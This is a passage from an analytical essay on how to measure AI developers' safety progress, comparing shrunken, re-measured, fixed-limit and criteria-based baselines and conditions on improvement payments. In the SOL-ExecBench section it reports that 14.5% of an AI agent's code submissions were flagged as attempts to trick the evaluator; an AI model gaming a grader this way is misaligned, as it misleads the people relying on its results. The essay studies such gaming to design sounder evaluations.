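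Suppose models fail 15% of the time on average, and their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. If developer A's baseline failure rate of 40% came from 200 prompts, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, the reliability is about 0.89, and the shrunken baseline is 37%. If it came from only 20 prompts, the reliability is about 0.45 and the shrunken baseline is 26%. If A's later failure rate of 10% is accurate, its measured improvement falls from 30 points to 27 with 200 baseline prompts and to 16 with 20.

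Shrinkage is fair on average but can be dangerous in a single case. It makes a model that fails 40% of the time look much safer when the test has only 20 prompts. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would do better to use the upper end of the confidence interval, which gives the developer a reason to ask for more testing. Shrinkage also removes only part of the gain from a deliberate weak start, because the formula treats failures caused by switching off a filter as partly bad luck.

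The remaining method is to measure the baseline again after choosing which models to follow. In the earlier example of ten identical models, the worst one showed a failure rate of 13.3% by chance. If the evaluator uses that result only to select the model and then runs a new baseline test, the expected rate is 10% on both the new baseline and the final test, which removes the false improvement. This requires one extra round of testing, and it doesn't help if the developer leaves the filter off for both baseline tests.

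### Measuring the distance to a fixed limit

A fixed outside standard, such as the hardware's limit in tests of code speed, can replace a baseline that someone might choose badly. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 problems in which an AI system has to speed up small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. For each problem, it calculates the shortest time the chip could take from the number of operations, the amount of data to move and the chip's maximum speeds. A program scores 0.5 if it matches the speed of a reference program and 1.0 if it reaches the hardware limit.

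In the earlier example, a model-written program ran in 10 milliseconds, and tuning the reference from 200 milliseconds to 20 cut the program's speed-up from 20 times to 2 times. If the hardware limit is 8 milliseconds, the program closed 99% of the gap between the untuned reference and the limit, or 83% of the gap from the tuned reference. A weak reference inflates this measure much less than it inflates the speed-up, though it still helps. Lin and colleagues reduced the remaining advantage by using an AI agent to build stronger references and by setting the scoring reference in advance for everybody.

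The agent's programs had a median score of 0.732, so there was room for improvement. But 14.5% of its submissions were flagged as attempts to trick the evaluator rather than run faster. Some early problems also had loopholes in their wording, so Lin and colleagues removed them. A fixed limit reduces the gain from a weak reference but doesn't make the test harder to cheat.

Safety tests also have a limit, since no model can give fewer than zero harmful responses, but a perfect score is a weaker guarantee than a hardware limit because a model with no failures on one set of prompts can still fail on others. Progress towards zero also has to be measured from the same starting point for every developer. Measured from each developer's own baseline, it is just the relative reduction, which puts developer A ahead by 75% to 50%. From a common reference of 10%, A has closed none of the gap and B has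 closed 80%.

Company policies have no equivalent of a hardware limit, so evaluators can score them against a written list of requirements. The research organisation SaferAI scored 12 developers' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18% (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*).

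They also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of its peers on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Grading the frameworks relative to the best one would give Anthropic 100% and the median company 53%. Under the fixed criteria, even a framework that combined every company's best ideas would earn only about half the marks. Fixed criteria also reveal when a company's framework gets worse, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

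The criteria cover what a company has promised in writing, not whether it keeps the promise or how well the safeguard works. Judging the text is partly subjective, and SaferAI had to decide how strict the rules of an inexperienced industry should be. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since the assessment. If SaferAI applies the same criteria to the new versions, a company that started at 8% will get no advantage from its low first score.

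Fixed standards still can't show how much of a good result came from a developer's own work. Harris and Liu therefore recommend mixing level and value-added measures for schools instead of relying on either alone. One of their reasons is that schools don't test children in the earliest grades, so those grades have no earlier score to subtract. Similarly, Quality Reporting Center's *Understanding the Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program* (2019) explains that in Medicare's program, a hospital without enough baseline data can earn only achievement points. A mixed scheme for AI would also have to score a developer's first model on achievement alone.

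### Floors, frozen baselines, outside testers and charges

A payer that still wants to reward improvement directly can attach conditions to the reward. Each of the four conditions in this table addresses a different fault.

| Condition | Fault it reduces | Fault it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute floor | Credit for a model that is still unsafe | Extra credit for a weak start once the model passes | No reward for real progress below the floor |
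| Frozen baseline | Targets that rise after good results, and slow declines that rolling comparisons miss | A low or unlucky first score, which now counts every year | The old test and model become less relevant |
| Outside testers | The developer's control over prompts, grading and settings | Chance, and weak starts that are real | Money, access and security precautions |
| Charge for backsliding | Payment for regaining lost ground | A weak first baseline | Developers pay for bad luck and may leave |

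Suppose a buyer pays $10,000 for each percentage point by which a developer cuts its failure rate. Developer A earns $300,000 for going from 40% to 10%, and Developer B earns $20,000 for going from 4% to 2%.

An absolute floor of 5% cuts A's payment to zero and doesn't change B's. If A later reaches 5%, however, it can claim $350,000 for the whole improvement since 40%, so the floor only delays the reward for a weak start. The buyer can prevent this by counting only improvement below the floor. A developer that ends at 2% then earns at most $30,000, however badly it began. But A then has no financial reason to go from 40% to 10%, the change that prevents the most harm. A floor also makes luck more important for models close to it. On a 200-prompt test, a model with a true failure rate of 6% has about a one-in-three chance of meeting a 5% floor.

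Freezing the baselines at 40% and 4% stops this year's good results from making next year's targets harder, but it can also hide a recent rise in failures. If A's failure rate rises from 10% to 12% in a year, A can still advertise a 70% reduction since the baseline. Publishing the change since the previous model as well would reveal the increase.

Outside testers matter most if A's 40% starting failure rate was inflated. Suppose they find that A had left a finished filter switched off, and that the model fails 12% of the time with the filter on. A's improvement then shrinks to two points and its payment to $20,000, the same as B's. If A's model really did start at 40%, the outside test confirms the $300,000 payment, even though the model is still five times as likely to fail as B's.

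Charges for backsliding affect neither developer until one of them gets worse. If A's rate rises from 10% to 20% and then returns to 10%, a scheme without charges pays it $100,000 for the recovery. With charges, the charge for the rise cancels that payment. But B would owe money after an unlucky test even if its model hadn't changed, so a buyer might ignore small rises that chance could explain. A developer could exploit that allowance by getting worse in small steps, unless the buyer also checked the total change against a frozen baseline.

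Other repairs change the comparison. A buyer could count improvement only from the better of a developer's own first result and an outside baseline, as in the training of the vision model. With an outside baseline of 10%, A would be measured from 10% and get no credit, while B would be measured from its own 4% and get credit for two percentage points. MSCI went further with its fund ratings, removing the improvement adjustment and keeping the level.

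Under Medicare's rule, how two developers rank against each other can depend on how well the other developers do. Suppose the median developer's model gives safe responses 90% of the time and the benchmark is 99%. Developer A, at 90%, gets 7 points for improvement, and developer B, at 98%, gets 9 for achievement. If the other developers improve until the median is 95% and the benchmark is 100%, A still gets 7 points but B drops to 6. A now outranks B, even though A's model fails five times as often and neither model has changed.

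No controlled test has yet tried any of these schemes on AI developers. The randomized trials involved teachers, and the Medicare evidence comes from hospitals. In AI, the outside baseline was tested on a model in training, and the hardware limit was tested on computer code. SaferAI has applied fixed criteria to developers' policies, and METR has examined Anthropic from the inside, but neither measured whether its work changed developers' behavior.

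The trials divided schools into large groups, but there are too few leading developers to do the same. A buyer could instead randomly assign some categories of harm to rolling baselines and others to fixed levels, announce the assignments before the first test, and compare developers' first scores in the two groups. Ten developers and ten categories would give 100 scores. These would not be fully independent, because one filter can affect several categories at once, but if developers consistently started lower in the categories with rolling baselines, which reward a low start, that would be hard to explain by chance.
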